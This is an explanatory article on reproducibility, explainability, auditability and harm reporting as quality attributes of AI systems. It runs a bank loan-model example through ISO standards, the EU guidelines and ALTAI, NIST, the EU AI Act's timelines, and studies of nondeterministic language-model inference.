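# Transparency and accountability as quality attributes of AI systems: reproducibility, explainability, auditability and reporting of negative impact

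## What a quality attribute is, and why these four are grouped

Some software quality researchers use the name "transparency and accountability" for a group of quality attributes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A quality attribute is a property by which people judge a system, such as speed or reliability in ordinary software. The group has four main attributes. Reproducibility means that someone, usually another team, can get the same result again under the same stated conditions. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in terms its audience understands. Auditability is the degree to which internal or external assessors can examine a system's data, design and behaviour. Reporting of negative impact covers how the people who build and run a system pass information about harm, or a risk of harm, to people who can act on it.

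A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has a use for all four attributes. Suppose its engineers train a model on the records of 50,000 past loans instead of writing the lending rules by hand. Each record lists the borrower's income, debts and job history, and whether the borrower repaid. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit those records closely. The weights hold whatever the model has learned from the data. For each new applicant, the model estimates the probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.20. An applicant refused at 0.23 would like to know why, and a regulator may want to know how many people like her were also refused.

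### From attribute to measure

Calling a program "reliable" means little until someone defines what counts as reliable. Engineers do this with a quality model, which breaks each broad attribute into narrower ones until each can be measured by a number or a checklist result. The standard example is ISO/IEC 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), which divides the quality of a software product into nine attributes and each of those into sub-attributes. ISO calls these "characteristics" and "subcharacteristics". Most research on software quality for machine learning adopts or extends this model, according to *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

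Take an online banking site. One of the nine attributes is reliability, and one of reliability's sub-attributes is availability. In a draft of the companion standard on measurement, ISO (2026) gives availability the measure

X = A / B

where A is the time the product actually ran and B is the time the schedule called for. A site that should have run for 720 hours in a month and ran for 713 scores about 0.99. Whether 0.99 is good enough is a separate decision. ISO sets no passing values, because these depend on the kind of product and on what its users need.

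Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, make the target an explicit link in the chain and start the chain with the thing that has the attribute. "Completeness" can be an attribute of a dataset, and "correctness" can be an attribute of a dataset or a trained model, with a different measure in each case. Their example compares two decision trees, which are models that sort cases through a series of branching questions. The targets are an F-score (a common accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of at least 95%, no more than 20 nodes, and a depth of no more than 5.

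| | F-score | Nodes | Depth | Meets the targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 95% | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Second tree | 97% | 300 | 10 | Only for accuracy |

The node and depth limits are there for interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how the model works. A loan officer could trace an application through 20 nodes on paper but could hardly do so through 300. If the team had written down only the accuracy target, it would have picked the second tree without noticing the loss of interpretability.

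### Why learned systems strain the chain

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, so anyone can in principle read the code to find out what the program will do. The bank's system instead learned its rule for refusing loans from customer data. Two banks could run identical training code on different customers' data and end up with different lending policies, so an inspector learns rather little from reading the code. Siebert and colleagues also cite a maxim from earlier work on machine-learning engineering that changing anything changes everything. If the bank adds a new input or a year of fresh data, it usually has to retrain the model, which may change its behaviour in cases nobody meant to affect.

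Some established measures do not work at all on learned components. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) searched for such measures in SQuaRE, ISO's family of quality standards. For example, cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, and engineers use it to find modules too tangled to maintain. A neural network has only one such path, so the measure returns the same value for networks of any size.

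A more fundamental problem is that correct behaviour is hard to write down. ISO's measure of functional completeness compares the number of missing functions with the number specified, which requires a list of functions. A system that detects pedestrians has no such list, only a large set of example images used in place of a specification. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose that domain experts split the data into meaningful parts, say by type of pedestrian and by weather, and evaluate each part separately. The bank could do the same for self-employed applicants or first-time borrowers. Unlike in the pedestrian case, though, it would only learn years later whether a borrower repays, and it would never learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

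Even within one well-chosen part, a learned component gets some cases right and others wrong, so whether the function works is no longer a yes-or-no question. ISO changed its definition of functional correctness for this reason when it adapted its quality model to AI. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes ISO as saying that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances." The bank's model also outputs probabilities. It gave the applicant at 0.23 a 77% chance of repaying, so if she would have repaid, that does not show a defect.

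Language models make this worse. Engineers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write. If the bank used one to draft its refusal letters, it would have no single correct letter to compare each draft with. SE-ML, a project on engineering practice for machine learning, reviewed 24 papers and cites one by Dobslaw and colleagues for the point that a property such as politeness must be judged over many outputs, because a pass or fail on a single output is little evidence of it.

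Much of the assurance for ordinary software comes before release, from checking the program against its specification. When the specification is this thin, assurance depends more on being able to investigate particular outcomes afterwards, which is roughly what the four attributes are for.

### Where the grouping comes from

The grouping appears in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the work with the decision trees. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE in Germany, Fujitsu and Nanzan University surveyed newer proposals for AI quality, including the European Union's ethics guidelines, a German specification and the guidelines of a Japanese industry consortium, and sorted the attributes into five groups. The first is "transparency and accountability", and the others cover fairness and well-being, security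 and data protection, technical robustness, and human oversight with its legal and ethical side. The transparency and accountability group also includes "minimization", which in the EU guidelines refers to minimizing negative impacts and is listed together with reporting them.

Siebert and colleagues present the list of attributes as a finding about the literature and don't argue for grouping these four. They also remark that the names of attributes are not yet settled. The EU guidelines list transparency and accountability as two separate requirements out of seven. The grouping is therefore a convenience, and the reason for it has to come from elsewhere.

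What happened when the same researchers built a quality model of their own is instructive. Fujitsu's accounting centre receives purchase order requests, which human clerks used to sort into three categories. A learned classifier took over the sorting, with a monitoring system to catch errors and a set of expert rules to correct them. For this system the researchers chose attributes and gave each an example measure or a checklist item. The four attributes fared unevenly:

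| Attribute | Nearest entry in the purchase-order model | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Stability | Cross-validation stability |
| Explainability | Interpretability | Number of parameters, depth |
| Auditability | None | None |
| Reporting of negative impact | None; "social impact" comes closest | Impact on employees |

Even in the filled rows, the match is loose. Stability concerns whether a model gives similar results after training on *different* subsets of the data, whereas reproducibility requires the conditions to stay the same. The number of parameters measures a model's size, which is at best a rough proxy for whether a person can follow it, because most readers could fail to understand even a small decision tree if its variables are cryptic.

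The empty rows have two plausible causes. The first is that errors in this use case do little harm. A purchase order in the wrong category takes somebody time to fix, and the correction rules exist to deal with it, but it doesn't deny a customer a loan. The second is that the quality model attaches attributes to things such as the trained model, the data and the hardware, whereas reporting harm is something an organisation does, with people responsible for doing it. Much of auditability also depends on who keeps the records and who may see them. Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet covered processes and roles. They also warn that their model is specific to its case, and a bank that copied it would have the same gaps.

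Siebert and colleagues report in the 2021 version that Fujitsu tested the attributes and measures with practitioners. In one case study, six people answered questions about 22 attributes, and 77% of the attributes were already known and in use. In another, 45% of 34 measures were in use. These figures are encouraging, but they come from very few people, all of whom built software or managed its development. An auditor or a customer refused by an AI system might have found different things missing from the list.

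ISO (2024) shares this gap with Fujitsu, as its quality model for AI systems has clauses on transparency but none on auditability or reporting. Explainability has had far more attention. SE-ML describes a review of 206 papers on the architecture of machine-learning systems, in which explainability is among the four most frequently mentioned attributes and accuracy is seventh. How often researchers mention an attribute does not show which attributes matter most to a bank or its customers.

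### Information, and someone who must answer

A better reason for grouping the four attributes starts from the difference between transparency and accountability. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about an AI system reaches the people concerned. Accountability also requires someone who must answer for the system. A useful definition comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, with courts, parliaments, auditors and professional bodies among the forums, but under his definition the actor could also be a bank.

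Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information without commitment. He accepts a wide range of consequences, including fines, forced resignations and ruinous publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to press for change. The stricter definition seems right for AI, since a company can publish a great deal about a model without giving anyone the standing to object.

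The word "accountability" also has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this relationship. In ordinary speech, "accountable" is often just praise, and Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue of this kind from accountability as a mechanism. Software standards use the word much more narrowly. ISO's draft on measurement treats accountability as part of security, and one of its measures divides the number of user actions in the log by the number that should be there, so the bank could score 1.0 without owing anyone an explanation.

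Now suppose the refused applicant lives in a country where a financial regulator can question banks and fine them. The regulator is the forum, the bank is the actor, and each of the four attributes supplies a different piece of evidence:

1. **Reporting of negative impact** tells the regulator that there is something to ask about. After an update, say, the bank notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled, and it files a report.
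2. **Reproducibility** fixes the facts. The bank runs the stored application through the stored version of the model and gets 0.23 again, which makes a one-off processing fault an unlikely cause.
3. **Explainability** supplies the reasons that the bank has to give. The applicant's short job history, it turns out, raised her score more than anything else.
4. **Auditability** lets the regulator check all of this with its own assessors, without taking the bank's word for it.

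The four attributes depend on one another, which is a better reason to group them than their appearance on the same list. If the bank cannot reproduce the refusal, its explanation may describe a later version of the model than the one that turned her down. If no outsider can check the explanation, she has only the bank's word that it is accurate.

All four pieces of evidence can remain just as good if the regulator loses its powers. The bank could publish its refusal rates, test results and the reasons for each decision, but an applicant who read them would still be without a loan, and nobody at the bank would have to respond. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where transparency gives forums the information they need but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

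The evidence also doesn't determine *who* must answer. Perhaps the bank bought the model from a software company, which trained it on records from a data broker, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal with a click. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole organisation responsible instead of sorting out the individuals. That works less well for the bank, because the provider (the company that developed the model) and the deployer (the bank) are separate organisations, each holding part of the records. Some law or contract has to settle which of them owes the regulator an explanation.

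## How ethics guidelines, standards and laws define the four attributes

A law or contract that requires the bank to be "transparent" or "auditable" is only as clear as its definition of the word, and the main frameworks define these words differently. The frameworks also put the four attributes under different headings, and which team in an organisation has to deal with an attribute often depends on the heading.

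### The EU guidelines and their checklist

An independent High-Level Expert Group wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group's members came from companies, universities, and consumer and labour organisations. In the guidelines, transparency covers traceability (the ability to follow an output back to the data and decisions behind it), explainability, and communication about what a system can and cannot do. Accountability covers auditability, the minimisation and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress, which means a remedy for people whom a system has harmed. The guidelines place reproducibility under technical robustness and safety, with accuracy and reliability, rather than under transparency or accountability.

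The group defines reproducibility and auditability in the usual way, except that reproducibility requires an experiment to behave the *same* way when repeated. Explainability covers both the system's technical workings and the human decisions around it, such as where to use it. Reporting means being able to report on the actions and decisions that led to an outcome, and to respond to the consequences. The group added that whistle-blowers, trade unions and others need protection when they raise concerns.

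The guidelines came with a checklist, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI piloted in the second half of 2019 and then revised. The final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, was published in July 2020. It keeps each of the four attributes under the same requirement but changes much of the wording within the requirements.

In ALTAI, explainability covers the technical processes and "the reasoning behind the decisions or predictions that the AI system makes", but no longer the human decisions included in the 2019 wording. The bank's model only estimated the applicant's risk at 0.23, and people chose to refuse everyone above 0.20. The bank should be able to explain that choice too under the 2019 wording, but under the 2020 wording it would need to explain only the 0.23.

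The checklist questions are also narrower than the text that introduces them. In that text, the group wants organisations to explain decisions to the people directly and indirectly affected, so that those people can contest them. The two questions that follow ask whether the organisation explained the decisions to "users" and whether it surveys users to find out if they understand. ALTAI's glossary distinguishes users, who operate or maintain a system, from "subjects", whom the system affects. The loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to the applicant.

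Reproducibility became a matter of degree in the 2020 glossary, which defines it as the closeness between the results of two actions with the same input and the same documented method. Two training runs whose accuracies differ by a tenth of a percentage point would not meet a strict reading of the 2019 definition, but they could meet the 2020 one once someone has decided how close the results must be.

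The group moved reporting from its own heading into a subsection called "risk management", which also covers trade-offs and redress. The subsection keeps much of the 2019 text, including the protection for whistle-blowers. But its only question about reporting is whether outsiders, such as suppliers, workers and affected people, can report problems to the organisation, not whether the organisation reports harm to anyone else. A bank with a good complaints address could answer yes without ever telling the regulator that its refusals of self-employed applicants had doubled.

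The most consequential deletion concerns trade-offs. In 2019 the group wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of a system "should not proceed in that form". ALTAI omits that sentence but keeps much of the surrounding passage, which advises teams to acknowledge the conflict, evaluate the risks and document the reasons for their choice. Suppose the bank can reach its accuracy target only with a model whose refusals nobody can explain. A team that follows the 2019 text may have to abandon the model, whereas a team that works only from the checklist can document its reasons and launch it. The 2019 guidelines still stand, and ALTAI still makes respect for fundamental rights a condition where explanation is impossible, but busy teams are more likely to open the checklist than the guidelines.

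ALTAI asks organisations to document conflicts among "the 6 aforementioned requirements" or between "ethical principles". The six leave out the seventh requirement, accountability, which includes auditability. If a bank's auditors want to see customer files and its privacy officer objects, the bank would therefore have to record the clash between auditability and privacy as a conflict between "ethical principles".

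### Two kinds of accountability in the ISO standards

Engineering standards use accountability in the narrower, security sense. The ISO/IEC 25010 quality model defines it as the degree to which someone can trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. If an employee changes the bank's cut-off from 0.20 to 0.25, the log should show whose account made the change.

*Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), extends this model to AI. It uses the familiar definition of transparency, as appropriate information that reaches the people concerned, and includes it in two places. In the product model, which describes the system itself, transparency is part of usability. In the quality-in-use model, which describes how well the system serves people in practice, it is part of satisfaction. Including it in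 both makes some sense, because a manual can be complete and still confuse the loan officers who use it. The definition covers all kinds of stakeholders, but a team that finds transparency under usability and satisfaction will probably think of users first, and of auditors and refused applicants later or not at all.

25059 gives much less space to accountability in Bovens's sense, in which someone must answer to a forum. A note on "societal and ethical risk mitigation" lists it with fairness, privacy, labour practices and several other items, but defines none of them. The standard also keeps the narrower security sense, which does have a definition, because it inherits every attribute of 25010 that it does not modify.

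ISO/IEC covers explainability only slightly better. The same note mentions it alongside transparency, and ISO/IEC says elsewhere that transparency helps with explainability. Reproducibility and auditability have no entries. ISO/IEC comes closest to auditability when it comments that outsiders find it hard to inspect the inner workings of a system with low transparency, and to reproducibility when it warns that systems that keep learning can give different results for the same inputs.

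A second edition of ISO/IEC (2023) is in preparation. National standards bodies voted on the draft, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), between December 2025 and March 2026. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date, and the first edition was still the published standard in June 2026. The draft would not close the gaps. Its main table has no row for reproducibility, explainability, auditability or reporting. It lists accountability under security, and transparency under "interaction capability", the new name for usability.

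The draft does add traceability, in a new model for AI services, and defines it as the degree to which someone can trace the outcomes of a service to or from the needs of its users. ALTAI uses the term differently, to mean following a piece of data through sampling, labelling, processing and decision. A bank manager who orders "traceability" from a supplier might therefore receive a document that links each feature to a business need, when she wanted to know which data and which model version were used to refuse an applicant.

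None of these definitions settles what "appropriate information" is. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the European adoption of ISO/IEC 12792, goes furthest towards an answer. It is a catalogue of things an organisation might disclose, on four levels:

| Level | What the bank might disclose |
|---|---|
| Context | Effects on borrowers and on the bank's own staff |
| System | Intended and precluded uses, logging, risk management |
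| Model | Algorithm, input features, training settings |
| Dataset | Origin, preparation and known biases of the 50,000 loan records |

The levels are modular, so if the bank buys its model, it can refer to the provider's documentation for the model level and write only the system level. This helps with the problem of many hands, since each organisation documents the part it knows about.

However, organisations can choose which items in the catalogue to disclose. An organisation may leave out source code because it is proprietary, or the name of a dataset's funder because a contract forbids disclosure. It may also withhold information if it decides that disclosure would do more harm than good. Unless a regulator or customer draws up its own list, the organisation judges what is "appropriate" to disclose, so two banks could both follow the taxonomy and publish very different amounts of information.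 CEN-CENELEC also distinguishes the transparency of a system from the transparency of an organisation, which is how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions. It deals mainly with systems, so it says little about reporting harm.

### NIST and Fraunhofer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the attributes differently in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of a trustworthy system, on the grounds that accountability presupposes transparency, and "explainable and interpretable" as another. In NIST's usage, transparency is about *what* happened in the system, explainability is about *how* it reached a decision, and interpretability is about *why*, including what the output means to the user.

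NIST uses "interpretability" differently from Siebert and colleagues' quality model, where it means that a person can follow how an AI model works. A loan officer might follow every branch of a small decision tree and still not know why the bank considers a short job history risky. The tree would then be interpretable under the quality model's definition but not quite under NIST's.

NIST mentions reproducibility in an appendix, among the concerns that set AI apart from ordinary software, rather than as one of its characteristics. It also treats telling people about incidents and errors as a task for organisations that manage AI risks, not as a characteristic. That seems right, since an organisation can make someone responsible for a task.

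Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published an assessment catalogue in 2021 with six dimensions, including transparency but not accountability. Explainability, reproducibility and auditability all come under transparency. The catalogue may group them this way because it is meant for people who assess AI systems, who want all three in order to find out what a system did and whether the developer's account of it is correct.

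### What the disagreements change

| Framework | Reproducibility | Explainability | Auditability | Reporting of negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Technical robustness | Transparency | Accountability | Accountability |
| ALTAI (2020) | Technical robustness | Transparency | Accountability | Accountability, inside "risk management" |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | No entry | Note on societal risk | No entry; transparency is closest | No entry |
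| ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) | No clause; training settings help | No clause; algorithm and features help | No clause; logging and access to internals help | No clause |
| NIST (2023) | A concern in an appendix | A characteristic, with interpretability | No characteristic; independent assessment is a task | A risk-management task |
| Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Not among the six dimensions |

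It hardly matters whether explainability is a heading or a subheading, as long as someone does the work. But how reproducibility is classified can change the work itself. If it counts as robustness, the engineers who test the model will check whether retraining gives similar accuracy. The people who deal with assessors will handle it if it counts as transparency, and they will check whether the bank can recompute one applicant's 0.23 from stored records. A bank that passes one of these tests, whichever it is, could still fail the other.

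Omitting an attribute from a quality model does more damage than misplacing it. One stated purpose of 25059 is to let an organisation check whether its list of quality requirements is complete by comparing it with the model. A bank with no plan for reporting harm could make that comparison and find nothing missing. Reporting has the weakest position in the table, probably because most of these frameworks describe products, which also explained its position in Siebert and colleagues' model.

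People can also use the same term but mean different things by it. A supplier could, in good faith, promise "accountability", deliver user logs, and cite an ISO standard in support. Whoever drafts the contract can easily avoid this by including the definition as well as the term.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 avoids much of this trouble because it mostly imposes duties, and a duty has to specify who must do what for whom. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The bank's loan model is in this group. Others, covered by Annex I, are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

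For high-risk systems, the four attributes turn into duties roughly as follows:

- **Records.** The provider must write technical documentation and build the system so that it logs events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control. Auditors and authorities depend on these records.
- **Information.** The provider must give the deployer instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits. The deployer must tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them.
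- **Explanation.** Under Article 86, a person whom such a decision significantly affects can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.
- **Incident reporting.** Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

The law gives the applicant the right to an explanation, which fills a gap left by ALTAI's questions about "users". The "main elements of the decision" also plausibly include the bank's cut-off of 0.20, so the law may require the explanation to cover the human choice that ALTAI dropped from its definition. The law has no separate requirement for reproducibility. The closest is a requirement that accuracy and robustness stay consistent over the system's life, although good records make it much easier to repeat a result.

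Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Its drafters argued that the technical standards and the national authorities were both late, and that keeping the old date would raise costs without good reason. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and risk management among the postponed duties.

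Other parts of the Act already apply. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, has applied since 2 August 2025, apart from the article on fines. The position in December 2026 is this:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models, and serious-incident reports for the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
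| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or other AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Records and information for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| Explanations and incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice probably the same dates as the row above |

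The last row depends on whether Articles 73 and 86 bind the bank yet, and it seems that they do not. Both articles concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, which are in Section 1 of the Act's Chapter III. The articles themselves kept their original date, which on its own would give a refused applicant a right to an explanation today, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter and they are in a different one. The amended Article 111 also suggests that they do not bind the bank yet, since the Act applies to a high-risk system in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Until the articles bind the bank, the applicant has to rely on other law, mainly the EU's data-protection rules, which already entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of certain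 automated decisions.

National market surveillance authorities gained their powers to enforce the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the records. Under the Omnibus, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer where necessary.

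Under Article 111, if one unit of a system is lawfully in service before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt from the new duties for as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank has no such deadline. It could put its loan model into service in November 2027 and owe refused applicants no explanation under the Act for as long as it left the design unchanged. The bank will have to retrain the model as its customers change, so its exemption depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, which the Omnibus leaves open.

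## Reproducibility: repeating a run and confirming a result

When the bank retrains its loan model, the applicant it refused at a score of 0.23 might score 0.19 and get her loan. Whether that is a failure of reproducibility depends on what was supposed to stay the same. The narrowest target is to get the same output from the same model, as when the bank recomputes her 0.23. A more demanding target is to get the same model from the same training recipe, so that anyone who trains on the same 50,000 records gets a model that treats her the same way. The most demanding target is to reach the same conclusion in a new study. If the bank's analysts conclude that a short job history predicts default, another team studying other borrowers should find the same.

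The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has names for such checks. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes them by who does the work and whose artifacts (code, data and other digital materials) they use:

| Term | Who gets the result again | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | Its own setup |
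| Reproducibility | An independent team | The authors' artifacts |
| Replicability | An independent team | Artifacts it develops itself |

In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", bringing computing into line with other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means what a "reproduced" badge means now. AI researchers still differ on what reproducibility involves. *AI Research is not Magic, it has to be Reproducible and Responsible* (Hrckova, Renoux and colleagues, 2024) requires the same data, code and conditions, whereas *Black Box or Open Science?* (Königstorfer, Haberl and colleagues) refers to an independent attempt using the original documentation.

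ACM's full definition also requires the second team to get the result "with stated precision". Two decimal places are enough for most of the bank's applicants. But if an applicant's risk comes out at 0.2001 on one computer and 0.1999 on another, whether she gets a loan depends on the fourth decimal place.

### Why the same model gives different answers

The bank's loan model is small and outputs a single number. Repeating a run is harder with the language model that drafts the bank's refusal letters, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and normally uses them to draw a token at random, so two letters from the same prompt can differ. Engineers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always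 picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then produce the same letter, but in practice the letters often still differ.

The trouble starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

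In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time, so both 4s are lost. In the second, the 4s are added together first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

That explains why the order matters, but not why it would change between two identical requests. Many engineers blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models, because a GPU has many cores working in parallel and they may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects this explanation for models that are answering requests. The company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit. They traced the differences to the load on the server instead:

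1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together.
2. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among the cores. With few requests, for example, it may split each sum into pieces so that no core sits idle.
3. A different division means a different order of addition, so the rounding changes and the scores shift slightly.
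4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can put the other one on top.
5. Every later token depends on the text so far, so from that point the two answers can drift apart.

Near-ties between possible next words are common enough for this to matter. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, while on another "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The wording of the applicant's letter can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

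Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The simplest measure of repeatability is the exact-match rate, the share of runs whose output is identical to a reference output. The most common text appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs, so with that text as the reference the rate was 7.8%. The measure is strict. It counts "Queens" and "New York City" as a mismatch, although Queens is part of New York City and both versions are correct. This strictness suits a loan decision, but for a letter the bank would do better to also check whether the stated reasons stayed the same.

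Small differences can still change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so have many chances to diverge. For one of these, accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points, compared with under 2 points for the two models without such working. When they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the spread on this test fell to practically zero for all four models. The 32-bit numbers take more memory, so the researchers also built a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32.

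### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab's fix was to rewrite the operations that contain long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component. The improved version still took 61.5% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% with the same approach in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

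Making one request repeatable can also slow the other requests on the same server, which an average slowdown doesn't show. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests shared a server with one that needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56% for every request. Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the computation always has the same shape, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than rewriting the operations.

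These deterministic settings don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular program. They varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused stored intermediate results. Three of four configurations passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every kind with Google's Gemma3-4B. The tests are strict because they compare the model's scores down to the last bit, rather than the words it produces, and the researchers note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

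A bank could therefore reserve the slow mode for cases where it must investigate a particular output. Some researchers doubt that determinism should be the goal, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for treating variability in outputs as valuable. They have a point about testing, since a single polite letter, even if repeatable, is little evidence that the model is usually polite. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend doing many random runs and reporting the average with error bars when resources allow, and using 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single run at temperature zero.

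### Models that change or disappear

All of these fixes require control of the server, which a bank that rents a hosted model does not have. Several companies have also withdrawn the settings that made outputs more predictable. Anthropic returns an error to developers who change the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the model ignores custom temperatures, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their code.

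Another such setting is the seed, a number that sets the random-number generator's starting point so that it makes the same "random" draws each time. Users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* point out that OpenAI has marked its seed parameter as deprecated. Cohere still offers one but warns that model updates may invalidate it.

Reproducibility suffers more when a company withdraws the model itself. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, according to its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. Nobody outside the company can now repeat an output from that model, so researchers who used it in a study can only try to reach the same conclusion with a different model.

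The bank can protect itself by choosing a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy, or by negotiating a notice period. If it can do neither, it can save each letter with its prompt, settings and model version, which auditors will want anyway. But the bank needs a model it can still run to find out what the system would have written if the applicant's job history had been longer.

### Training the same model twice

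Randomness in training is mostly deliberate. The software typically starts from random weights and shuffles the records, and a seed fixes both. Suppose the bank trains its loan model five times on the same data, changes only the seed, and gets these results:

| Seed | Accuracy | Applicant's estimated risk | Decision at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 0.23 | Refuse |
| 2 | 91.6% | 0.18 | Accept |
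| 3 | 90.9% | 0.21 | Refuse |
| 4 | 91.4% | 0.25 | Refuse |
| 5 | 91.4% | 0.19 | Accept |

The usual measure is the standard deviation across seeds. Accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an engineer would reasonably call the training recipe stable. But the applicant's score varies by about 0.03, which is enough to move her across the cut-off. A bank that reports only the spread in accuracy will not notice that some of its refusals depend on the seed. It could also measure the share of applicants whose decision changes between seeds, and send those applicants to a loan officer.

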